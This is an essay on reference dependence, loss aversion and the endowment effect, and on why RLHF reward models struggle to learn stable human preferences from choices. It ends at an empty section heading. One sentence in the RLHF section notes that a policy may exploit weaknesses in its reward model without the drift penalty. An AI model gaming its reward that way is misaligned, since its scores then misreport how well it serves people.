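# Reference Dependence, the Endowment Effect and the Problem of Learning Stable Human Preferences

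## What it means to learn a preference from someone's choices

Reference dependence is people's tendency to value an outcome as a gain or loss from a starting point, called the reference point, so that the outcome's value changes when the reference point does. The reference point can be what a person has, what she expects, or what someone has just shown her. The best-known case is the endowment effect, in which owners of a good ask more for it than other people will pay. Reference dependence now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI systems on human choices and ratings, and the usual methods assume that each person's answers reflect one stable ranking.

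Suppose a woman owns a coffee mug and has an AI assistant that buys and sells things for her. The assistant asks for the lowest price at which it may sell the mug, and she answers $7. This is her willingness to accept (WTA), the least she would take to give up the mug. Now suppose the same mug is still on the shop's shelf, and the assistant asks how much it may spend on it. She answers $3. This is her willingness to pay (WTP), the most she would give to get the mug.

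The two prices are close to real ones. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) split 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a mug and marked the prices at which they would sell it. Buyers marked the prices at which they would buy one. Choosers had no mug and chose between a mug and cash at each price. The median valuation was $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Each student was in only one group, so the example of one woman with both prices is somewhat simplified. But in some of the experiments that Horowitz and McConnell (1999) collected in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, on goods from chocolates to nuclear waste repositories, the same people gave both buying and selling prices.

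Standard economic theory predicts almost no gap. Owning a mug makes her slightly richer, and a richer person can afford to hold out for more, but a mug's worth of wealth should barely move her price. (A common explanation of the gap is loss aversion, the greater weight of losses over equal gains.)

### A ranking that stays put

A preference is a comparison between options, such as preferring X to Y. Some economists have defined it as nothing more than choice, a view known as revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take it to be a judgment that explains choice. An assistant needs to learn something like this judgment. It can repeat past choices from a log, but in a new situation it needs to know what produced them.

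Theorists usually require a person's preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

Both completeness and transitivity can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the case of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. It also describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between one cup and the next, so a drinker may be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still much prefer one end of the row to the other. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers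 A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each of three swaps and end with the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer.

The mug owner's preferences are complete and transitive in either role, at least over the options she ranks. As an owner she ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $6. As a buyer she ranks $4 above the mug and the mug above $2. The problem appears only when the two lists are combined, because together they imply that she prefers $4 to $6. A stable preference must therefore meet further conditions, which theorists call invariance.

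Description invariance requires that a person's ranking of options not depend on how the options are worded. "Ninety of 100 patients survive the operation" and "ten of 100 die" describe the same operation, so a patient should respond to both alike. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), observed that this principle is so basic that theorists tacitly assume it and rarely state it as a testable axiom.

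Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), defined procedure invariance as the requirement that equivalent methods of elicitation, such as choosing and pricing, give the same order of preference. If she picks the mug over $5, she should also price it above $5. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), explained that if either kind of invariance fails, nobody can represent her preferences as the maximisation of utility.

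Learning her preference from the mug also requires a condition that economists long took for granted, that her ranking should not depend on what she currently holds. The Simon Fraser experiment makes it harder to treat the mug result as a failure of procedure invariance, on the grounds that buying and selling are two ways of asking for a price. Choosers, like sellers, marked a form that would send them home with either a mug or some cash, so the possible outcomes were identical. Yet the median for the sellers, who already had a mug, was more than twice as high.

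### From a ranking to a number

A steadier version of the owner would value the mug at $5 whether or not she had it. Suppose her options are $3, $5, $7 and the mug. We can score each option by counting the options she ranks no higher than it, including itself. The $3 scores 1, the mug and the $5 score 3 each, and the $7 scores 4. She always prefers the option with the higher score, and economists call such a score a utility. We can count this way because her ranking is complete, meaning that she can compare any two options. The scores match her preferences because the ranking is also transitive, so anything she ranks above the mug also ranks above whatever she ranks below it. By the theorem, a finite set of options has a utility function exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

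Only the order of these numbers matters. Replacing the 4 with 400 would represent her preferences equally well, so averages of such scores are meaningless. To measure distances between options, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. This construction needs extra axioms about how she treats risk. Even then, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and her numbers can't be compared with anyone else's.

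The construction fails at the first step for the actual mug owner. She refuses to sell the mug for $5, so its number would have to be higher than the number for $5, but she also refuses to buy it at that price, so its number would have to be lower.

### How developers train on choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, by trial and error, to produce outputs that people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach simulated robots and game-playing agents. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people could recognise but not easily define with a formula.

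With language models, the procedure starts with two answers to the same prompt, from either one model or two. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma", and the other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a suggestion to check for recent news.

An annotator then labels the pair, here in favour of the Ramaphosa answer. The form of the question varies widely. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, a public site that allows ties, and a plain thumbs up or down. He says almost everyone trains on comparisons between two answers, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected".

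Next comes a statistical model that connects labels to scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

The odds of preferring A depend only on the difference between the two scores. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow that difference. If A scores one point more than B, the annotator picks A 50% of the time when β = 0, about 73% when β = 1, and about 95% when β = 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists know the same formula as the binary logit model of choice.

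Many RLHF papers leave β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. This is harmless as long as β is the same for every person and question, because doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Developers then fit the reward model. They commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the model scores both answers equally, the label has a probability of 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer two points higher, with β = 1, the probability rises to 88% and the penalty falls to 0.13. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 6 has no meaning by itself.

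In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them in place of the annotators. Training pushes the policy towards a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but keep the same formula for the labels.

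Averaging preference scores requires knowing how far apart the options are, not just their order. The Bradley-Terry model estimates these distances without asking people to choose between lotteries. The estimated gap is large when people nearly always choose the same option and small when their choices are split. Averaging the resulting scores still needs a justification, which Lambert traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but Lambert argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for RLHF labels.

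Inverse reinforcement learning is an older, related method that works from behaviour instead of labels. It looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour observed, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. An assistant that watched the owner turn down $5 for her mug would infer that it is worth more than $5 to her. If it had watched her leave the same mug on the shelf at $4, it would have inferred less than $4. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes preference learning as a search for the same hidden reward function, using comparisons instead of demonstrations. Both approaches share the weakness that they can infer a goal from behaviour only by assuming a theory of how people turn goals into behaviour. A formula like the one above, with its β, is such a theory.

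### Where the assumptions enter the formula

Representing preferences with r makes them complete and transitive, because r gives each output a single number. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order cannot form a cycle. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, but left those comparisons out of the database, so the reward model was trained only on pairs that contractors could compare. Cycles are harder to avoid when developers pool many people's preferences. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every individual is consistent, which is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle.

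Whether r assumes description invariance depends on its input. In the theory of choice, r scores outcomes, so every description of the same outcome gets the same score. In a language model, r scores text, so a paraphrase can get a different score, which is reasonable when people care about the wording of an answer. The assumption is needed again when the text stands for something in the world. "You keep your mug" and "you turn down $5" can describe the same event, and an assistant that acts on events needs to give that event a single score.

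The formula has no term for how the label was obtained, so it assumes procedure invariance. But in an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing only the wording of the question shifted the preferences that participants gave.

The difference r(A) − r(B) also leaves out what the annotator holds, expects or has just seen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, as one of the model's assumptions about preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) doubt this in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, because a person's preferences may shift as she labels successive examples.

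Whatever the scores don't explain is treated as noise, governed by β. (Christiano and colleagues added a second kind of noise, a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people slip even on easy comparisons.) Treating unexplained choices as noise is sensible for slips of attention, but not for the mug. Suppose the assistant records the owner's choices between the mug and various sums of money, half of them made when she owns it and half when she does not. Below $3 she always takes the mug, and above $7 she always takes the money. In between, she keeps the mug when she owns it and takes the money when she doesn't, so the record splits evenly. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled record would suggest that she values the mug at around $5 and wavers a good deal, even though she never wavers in either role.

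*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, presents Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and denies that it makes human values literally scalar. A developer could also improve the fit by giving r another input, so that the mug has one score for an owner and another for a buyer. But the assistant would then have two values for one mug and would still need to decide how to respond to an offer of $5. If the owner's and the buyer's answers are both sincere, it is unclear what the assistant has learned.

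## Reference dependence and loss aversion

In theories of reference dependence, the owner and the buyer score the mug differently because they have different reference points. U(x | r) is the value a person puts on an outcome x when her reference point is r. Her preferences are reference-dependent if U(x | r) changes with r while x stays the same.

A new reference point can change how much a person values outcomes without changing what she chooses. If a low starting point made every outcome feel better by the same amount, she would be happier but would rank the outcomes as before, and nobody could detect the change from her choices. An assistant that learns from choices runs into trouble when a new reference point reverses a ranking, as it does for the mug and $5.

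Kahneman and Tversky produced such a reversal in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing. In a second problem, people imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. In both problems, the choice is between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people chose the certain option when the outcomes were framed as gains, and the gamble when they were framed as losses.

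### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory, their account of risky choice, on answers like these. The theory assigns value to gains and losses instead of final wealth. The economist Harry Markowitz had suggested something similar in 1952. The value function is zero at the reference point and reflects both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, but the mug example involves no probabilities.

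Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function a formula and estimated its parameters:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The 2.25 is λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. On this scale, a $100 gain has a value of about 58 and a $100 loss has a value of about −129. A $200 gain has a value of about 106, a little less than twice that of a $100 gain, because the exponent is below 1.

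Diminishing sensitivity alone can explain the reversal in the 1979 problems. With unweighted probabilities, a certain gain of 500 has a value of 237 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 has a value of 218, so the certain gain is preferred. Multiplying both values by −2.25 gives the values of the corresponding losses, and the gamble is then preferred because its value is less negative. Loss aversion makes both losses worse in the same proportion, so it does not affect the choice between them. It matters when someone weighs a loss against a gain, as the mug owner does in every sale.

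The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions at a computer. In one set of questions, they faced an even chance of losing $100 or winning some other sum, and the median student wanted that sum to be $202. In another, they compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger sum. The median student wanted the possible win to be $62 larger to make up for the extra $30 loss. When the researchers added $70 to all the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything, the median student wanted only $29 more to make up for the $30. A utility function over final wealth can't easily explain why adding $70 would make so large a difference.

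Still, this is weak evidence for a number as widely used as 2.25. The students received $25 whatever they chose, although Tversky and Kahneman argued that real stakes had made little difference in similar experiments. When students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55.

The case for a kink at the reference point is stronger than the case for any particular λ. Standard theory explains caution about gambles by the diminishing value of wealth, but Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this cannot plausibly account for caution over small stakes. Suppose that someone, however rich she is, is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $2. Under standard theory, she would have to refuse any even bet with a possible loss of $4, even if she could win a billion dollars. Under loss aversion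 with λ = 2 and no curvature, she is indifferent to any even bet whose possible gain is twice the possible loss.

### From λ to two prices

In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991), Tversky and Kahneman extended the value function to choices without risk. They treated gains and losses in each good separately, with money as one of the goods. Suppose the woman values gaining a mug as much as gaining G dollars. The sums are small, so we can ignore the value function's curvature.

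As a seller, she gains the price p and loses the mug, a loss that counts as λG. She sells if p is at least λG, so WTA = λG. As a buyer, she gains the mug, worth G, and loses p dollars, a loss that counts as λp. She buys if G is at least λp, so WTP = G/λ. The ratio WTA/WTP is therefore λ².

If the buyer does not feel ordinary spending as a loss, she buys whenever G is at least p, so WTP = G and the ratio is λ.

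The same two prices then have two interpretations. If she treats giving up either the mug or money as a loss, $7 and $3 imply that λ is about 1.53 and that gaining the mug is worth $4.58. If she treats only giving up the mug as a loss, λ is about 2.33 and gaining the mug is worth $3. An assistant would have to know whether she treats spending money as a loss before it could infer the mug's value from her prices.

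The choosers in the Simon Fraser experiment help separate these readings. Choosers lose nothing whichever option they take, so their price should be G. If buyers had weighted the loss of money as heavily as sellers weighted the loss of a mug, the choosers' price would have been about $4.52. It was $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87, which suggests a λ of about 2.3 for mugs and only 1.1 for money. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people do not count money budgeted for a purchase as a loss. That can hardly apply to every purchase, though, since people feel a loss when they exceed their budgets.

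### What the reference point is

All of these calculations require a specified reference point. Kahneman and Tversky usually assumed this was what a person currently has, but acknowledged that people sometimes judge an outcome against an expectation or an aspiration.

Goals can serve as reference points. Among almost ten million marathon times, Allen and colleagues (2017) found about 300,000 in the three minutes before the four-hour mark and about 212,000 in the three minutes after it. Pope and Schweitzer (2011) studied 2.5 million putts by professional golfers. Tournament results depend only on total strokes, yet from the same distance, the golfers' success rate was about two percentage points higher when a miss would have left them over par (the standard score for the hole) than when sinking the putt would have taken them under it.

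Reference points can also move within a day. Camerer and colleagues (1997) found that New York taxi drivers worked shorter days when they were earning more per hour, as if they stopped on reaching a target income. Henry Farber disputed this, partly because hourly earnings vary so much over a day that drivers hardly have a "daily wage" to respond to. Thakral and To (2017) used records of every New York taxi trip in 2013 and found that recent earnings had the strongest effect on when drivers stopped. They concluded that the target adjusts during the shift, so that by the eighth hour, earnings from the first few hours have little effect on the decision to stop.

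With this many candidates, a researcher can explain almost any behaviour by picking the reference point afterwards. Researchers have similar freedom in how they group outcomes. Someone with λ = 2.25 and no curvature refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but accepts two such bets as a package, because the package has only a one in four chance of losing money overall. She could refuse a series of risky trades if an assistant asked her to approve them one at a time, but might approve the week's trades in a single request.

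### The Kőszegi-Rabin model

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, tried to remove some of this freedom by tying the reference point to expectations. In their model, a person's utility from an outcome c is

U(c | r) = m(c) + Σ μ(m_k(c_k) − m_k(r_k))

The first term, m(c), is consumption utility, the value of having c regardless of what she expected. The sum is gain-loss utility, with one term for each good k, including money. For each good, she compares the consumption utility she gets with the consumption utility she would have got at the reference point. In the simplest version, μ(z) = ηz if the difference z is a gain and ηλz if it is a loss, where η is the weight on gains and losses relative to consumption utility.

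The reference point r is what a person recently believed would happen. If she thought several outcomes were possible, she compares the actual one with each of them, weighting each comparison by that outcome's probability. Someone who gets $50 after expecting an even chance of $0 or $100 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100, and the loss weighs more.

People usually expect to keep what they have, so their expectations often match their current holdings. But an employee who expected $60,000 and gets $50,000 is likely to feel a loss, even though she is richer than before. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither has lost anything she owned. A shopkeeper doesn't feel each sale as a loss, because he expected to sell the item.

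In this model, an owner who expects to keep her mug loses both its consumption value v and a further ηλv if she sells, while each dollar she receives is worth 1 + η. Her two prices become

WTA = v(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

WTP = v(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

With η = 1, prices of $7 and $3 imply that v is $4.58 and λ is about 2.06. The same pair of prices can therefore give a λ of 1.53, 2.06 or 2.33, depending on the model, so we can't assume that an estimate from one model holds in another.

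Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly. They define a personal equilibrium as a plan that a person would carry out if she expected to. Suppose she knows the price of the mug in advance. Below $3 she will buy it and above $7 she won't, whatever she had expected. Between those prices, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria, because going home without the mug would feel like a loss if she had expected to buy it, and spending the money would feel like a loss if she had expected not to.

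If she can choose between these plans beforehand, her best plan is to follow consumption utility and buy whenever the price is below $4.58. Loss aversion then doesn't affect what she does, and an assistant that watched her would learn the mug's value to her. But this result depends on her knowing the price and the possibilities in advance.

Loss aversion returns under uncertainty. With the same numbers, a woman who never expected to get the mug will pay up to $3. If she thought she had an even chance of getting it free, she has become attached to it and will pay up to $3.79. If she was nearly certain of getting it free, she will pay almost $4.58. Her maximum also depends on the price she expected. If she was sure she would buy the mug for $1 and the price turns out to be higher, she will pay up to $4.93, but if she expected $2, she will pay up to $5.27. An assistant that told her about a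 likely bargain would therefore change the maximum price it was trying to learn.

Better incentives for honesty do not solve this problem. In a standard laboratory method, people state a price, the experimenter draws another at random, and they trade at the drawn price if their stated price allows it. Economists designed the method so that nobody could gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that if their model is right, people with different expectations will give different answers, even though everyone is answering as well as they can.

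### Tests of the expectations theory

Ericson and Fuster (2011) tested the theory by holding ownership fixed and changing what people expected. They gave 45 people the same item and offered them a swap that might turn out to be impossible. People with a 10% chance of having to keep their item were more willing to swap than people with a 90% chance. The theory predicts this, since someone who expects to keep an item becomes attached to it.

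Heffetz and List (2014) ran three similar experiments with 560 people and found no significant effect of the odds. But they also gave each person a random item, and people tended to keep whichever one they had received.

Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019) tried the opposite manipulation, adding a chance that owners would have to give up their item whatever they chose. Owners who expect to lose an item should be less attached to it, and under some versions of the theory, WTP should even rise above WTA. WTP never exceeded WTA in any of the three experiments. In two of them, WTA stayed roughly 50% above WTP across a range of odds, and only the other experiment's results moved in the predicted direction.

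Being told a probability may not be enough to change what people expect. In a 2018 working paper, Heffetz had people roll a die 18 times to get a feel for a one-in-six chance before they decided. The predicted effect then appeared in experiments on swaps, but the same procedure made no such difference in experiments on paid work.

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. Some people seem to be gain-seeking, with a λ below 1, whereas earlier experimenters had assumed that everyone is loss-averse. The theory predicts that gain-seeking people will respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so the average response could be close to zero even if the theory is right about both groups.

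To check this, the researchers first measured gain-loss attitudes. At the University of Bonn, they gave each of 1,024 people one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and asked how much they liked and wanted each object. They estimated a high λ for people who favoured their assigned object unusually strongly. The same people then received an object from a different pair and could exchange it. In one condition, they also faced a 50% chance of a forced exchange.

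The effect of the forced-exchange condition rose with λ. It made strongly loss-averse people more willing to exchange and gain-seeking people less willing. This difference didn't show in the average result, which looked like another failure for the theory because about 38% chose to exchange in each condition.

In the companion experiment, 500 people recruited at the University of California, San Diego, were paid to transcribe blurry Greek text. Each person had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents per task and otherwise received either $20 or nothing, regardless of how much they did. Raising the chance of the $20 from 5% to 45% left the reward for extra work unchanged, yet people planned to do about 26% more work. The increase was larger among more loss-averse people.

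These are the best tests so far, and they favour a role for expectations, but the detailed results fit the theory less well. In Bonn, the effect of forced exchange turned positive at a λ of about 1.5, rather than at 1 as the theory predicts. Taking λ into account also explained only about 2% of the variation in who exchanged. In San Diego, gain-seeking people still planned slightly more work on average, although the theory predicts that they would plan less. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that current holdings, attention and other influences probably matter as well. If so, the reference point is some mixture of these and expectations, and an assistant would need to know what a user had been expecting as well as what she owned. A log of trades doesn't record her expectations or how much weight they carried.

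### How large λ is

The best available average for λ is 1.955, lower than 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) calculated it in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* from 607 estimates in 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. There is a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Differences between study designs explained little of the variation in the estimates.

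Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with two smaller reviews that found lower values of λ. A review of 17 studies of financial gambles put λ at 1.31, and one of 33 studies of brand choice put it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. The choice of λ affects the estimate of the mug's value. If an assistant divided the owner's $7 by λ to estimate what gaining the mug is worth, it would get $5.34 with a λ of 1.31, $3.58 with 1.955 and $3.11 with 2.25.

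The narrow interval around 1.955 is for the mean, and individuals vary much more. In both of Campos-Mercade and colleagues' experiments, about three quarters of people were classified as loss-averse and one quarter as gain-seeking. But in San Diego, even after each person had made 30 decisions about paid work, the researchers couldn't statistically tell whether λ was above or below 1 for half of the participants with usable data. Chapman and colleagues (2024) also found about a quarter of students to be gain-seeking, but in the general population the share was as high as 59%.

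A person's λ may not carry over from one kind of decision to another either. Earlier research found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between different measures of loss aversion. In San Diego, the correlation between λ estimated from work and λ estimated from lotteries was only 0.09, and the lottery measure did not predict how people responded to the change in expectations. This evidence makes it hard to defend measuring the mug owner's λ with a few gambles and then using it to correct her selling price.

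### Whether λ measures a preference

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2018) argued that losses do not generally weigh more than gains. Sometimes losses have more impact, sometimes gains do, and sometimes neither does. They also argued that much of the classic evidence has a different explanation. An owner who keeps her mug avoids a loss but also leaves things as they are, so a preference for inaction would produce the same behaviour.

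Mrkva and colleagues (2020) replied with *Moderating Loss Aversion*, which drew on five samples totalling 17,720 people. They found that people with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss-averse about it, but that loss aversion was present at every level of knowledge. This is good evidence against the view that loss aversion is an artefact of a few laboratory tasks. Gal and Rucker still have a good point about the mug, though, because λ can usually be above 1 without loss aversion being the reason an owner won't sell. Later work also found gain-seeking minorities, which fits the claim that people are loss-averse on average better than the claim that everyone is.

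A more radical doubt is whether λ reflects any attitude to losses at all. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) had people value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is a complicated way of describing $2.50. The mirrors involved no risk and no possible loss, so neither risk attitudes nor loss aversion should have affected how people valued them. Yet the patterns that prospect theory describes appeared in the mirrors too, often as strongly as in the lotteries, and people who showed them in one task tended to show them in the other. Oprea interprets this as evidence that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

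Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. They valued a plainly better option below a worse one (a violation of dominance) five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. Their answers produced the similarity between lotteries and mirrors. The other quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly.

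Oprea replied that this last finding depends on looking at medians. He said the full distribution of answers in the more careful quarter of participants resembles that of the whole sample, and their errors still lean clearly in the direction prospect theory predicts. He also thinks the comment overstates how confused people were. In *Reply to Data Colada*, a shorter response to the research-methods blog that also carried the criticism, Oprea denied that he had rejected prospect theory as a description of behaviour. He was asking whether the theory describes people's tastes or their difficulty with the task.

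If three quarters of the participants misread a task, the task is poor evidence about how people value things they understand. But random confusion doesn't explain why people who passed the questions leaned consistently in one direction. Estimates of λ from lotteries probably reflect both loss aversion and errors in working out what the lottery is worth, in proportions that nobody has yet established.

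Oprea could identify the errors because each mirror has a correct value that is the same for everybody, such as $2.50. The mug has no such value, so when its owner asks $7 for it, an assistant cannot check how much of that price is a mistake.

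## The endowment effect: experiments and competing explanations

Loss aversion is the usual explanation of the mug owner's $7, but there are several serious competing explanations. Some economists suspect that much of the gap between her two prices comes from how experimenters ask for them. Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, illustrated it with an economist they knew who had bought some Bordeaux at $10 a bottle. The wine later sold for $200 a bottle at auction. He drank some occasionally, but would neither sell a bottle nor buy another at the auction price.

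Someone who has owned something for years may have grown attached to it. Experimenters rule this out by handing out ordinary goods at random, shortly before offering a trade. People given a mug should, on average, like mugs as much as people not given one. Any large difference in how much the two groups value a mug must then come from ownership, or from something else in the way the experiment treats owners.

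### Mugs, chocolate and tokens

The simplest experiment of this kind involves no prices. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave every student in one class at the University of Victoria a coffee mug. After they filled in a short questionnaire, he offered to swap each mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. To accept, students only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. A second class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and a third class simply chose between the two.

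| What students started with | Left with a mug | Left with chocolate | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | 11% | 76 |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% | 87 |
| Nothing | 56% | 44% | 55 |

If starting with a mug made no difference, roughly the same share of each class would have left with one. A shortage of cash can't explain the result, and neither can bargaining habits, because there was nothing to bargain over.

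Knetsch's second experiment makes it less likely that indifference between the items fully explains why students keep the one they have. At Simon Fraser University, he gave 41 students two small chocolate bars each and asked for the least money they would accept for them. He gave another 39 students two dollars each and asked for the fewest bars they would accept for the money. On average, the students who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83, while those who started with money valued one at about $0.90.

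Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested whether the effect would persist in a market, where people can see prices and learn from earlier rounds. In their first experiment, 44 economics students at Cornell began by trading tokens. The experimenters told each student how much cash they would pay her for a token, an amount that varied between students. They then gave every second student a mug, which sold for $6 at the university bookstore, and the students traded the mugs.

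In theory, the 22 mugs in this market should have ended up with the 22 students who valued them most. The experimenters had handed out the mugs without regard to taste, so about half of those students would have started without one, and about 11 mugs should have changed hands.

Token trading was close to the predicted 11 trades per round, with 12, 11 and 10 trades in three rounds. In four rounds with mugs, there were 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would not pay more than $2.75 in the first round or $2.25 in the others. The gap did not narrow over the rounds.

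The tokens were a control. If students had misunderstood the form, or had asked high and offered low out of habit, they should have done the same with tokens. In a later experiment with 59 students, the researchers also drew the price at random, so nobody could influence it. The median seller still wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

### Sellers, buyers and choosers

In the Simon Fraser experiment, choosers, who picked between a mug and cash, valued the mug almost exactly as buyers did. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that the gap between selling and buying prices comes mainly from reluctance to sell rather than reluctance to pay.

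They repeated this experiment with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, leaving the price tags on the mugs. The median seller wanted $7.00, the median chooser valued the mug at $3.50, and the median buyer offered $2.00. Theory predicted 19 trades between buyers and sellers, but only one took place.

Sellers again wanted about twice as much as choosers, but this time choosers also valued the mug well above buyers. The results imply a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.0 for mugs and 1.75 for money, compared with about 2.3 and 1.1 at Simon Fraser. The reluctance to sell is therefore well supported, but the evidence that buyers hardly mind parting with their money depends a good deal on the experiment.

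Owning something does not seem to make people find it more attractive. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Kahneman in which half of a class of 63 students received pens and the other half received a token for an unspecified gift. All the students ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness, then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Among the students who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others, yet the pen owners had not ranked pens any higher. Kahneman and colleagues interpreted this to mean that ownership mainly adds to the pain of giving something up.

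### How large the gap is

Across studies, people typically ask for two to three times as much to give up a good as they would pay to get it, but the ratio varies widely. Horowitz and McConnell analysed 201 experiments from 45 studies and found a mean ratio of 7.17 and a median of 2.60. A few extreme results raise the mean. The largest ratio in their main analysis was 113, and that analysis excluded a ratio of 2,858 from a study of salmonella contamination.

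The ratio depends heavily on the type of good:

| Type of good | Average WTA/WTP |
|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods, such as clean air | 10.4 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 |
| Ordinary private goods, such as mugs | 2.9 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 2.0 |

Horowitz and McConnell found that the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay is higher for goods that are less like those people ordinarily buy. Real payments did not produce significantly lower ratios than hypothetical ones. Students had lower ratios than the general public, which suggests that the field's heavy reliance on student subjects has not inflated the ratio.

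Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed most of this with a larger set of studies, in which the average ratio was 3.28. However, Horowitz and McConnell found higher ratios in experiments that used procedures designed to give participants an incentive to answer honestly, while Tuncel and Hammitt found significantly lower ratios in such experiments. Tuncel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps in more recent studies, and changes in study methods explain only part of the decline.

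### Why wealth does not explain it

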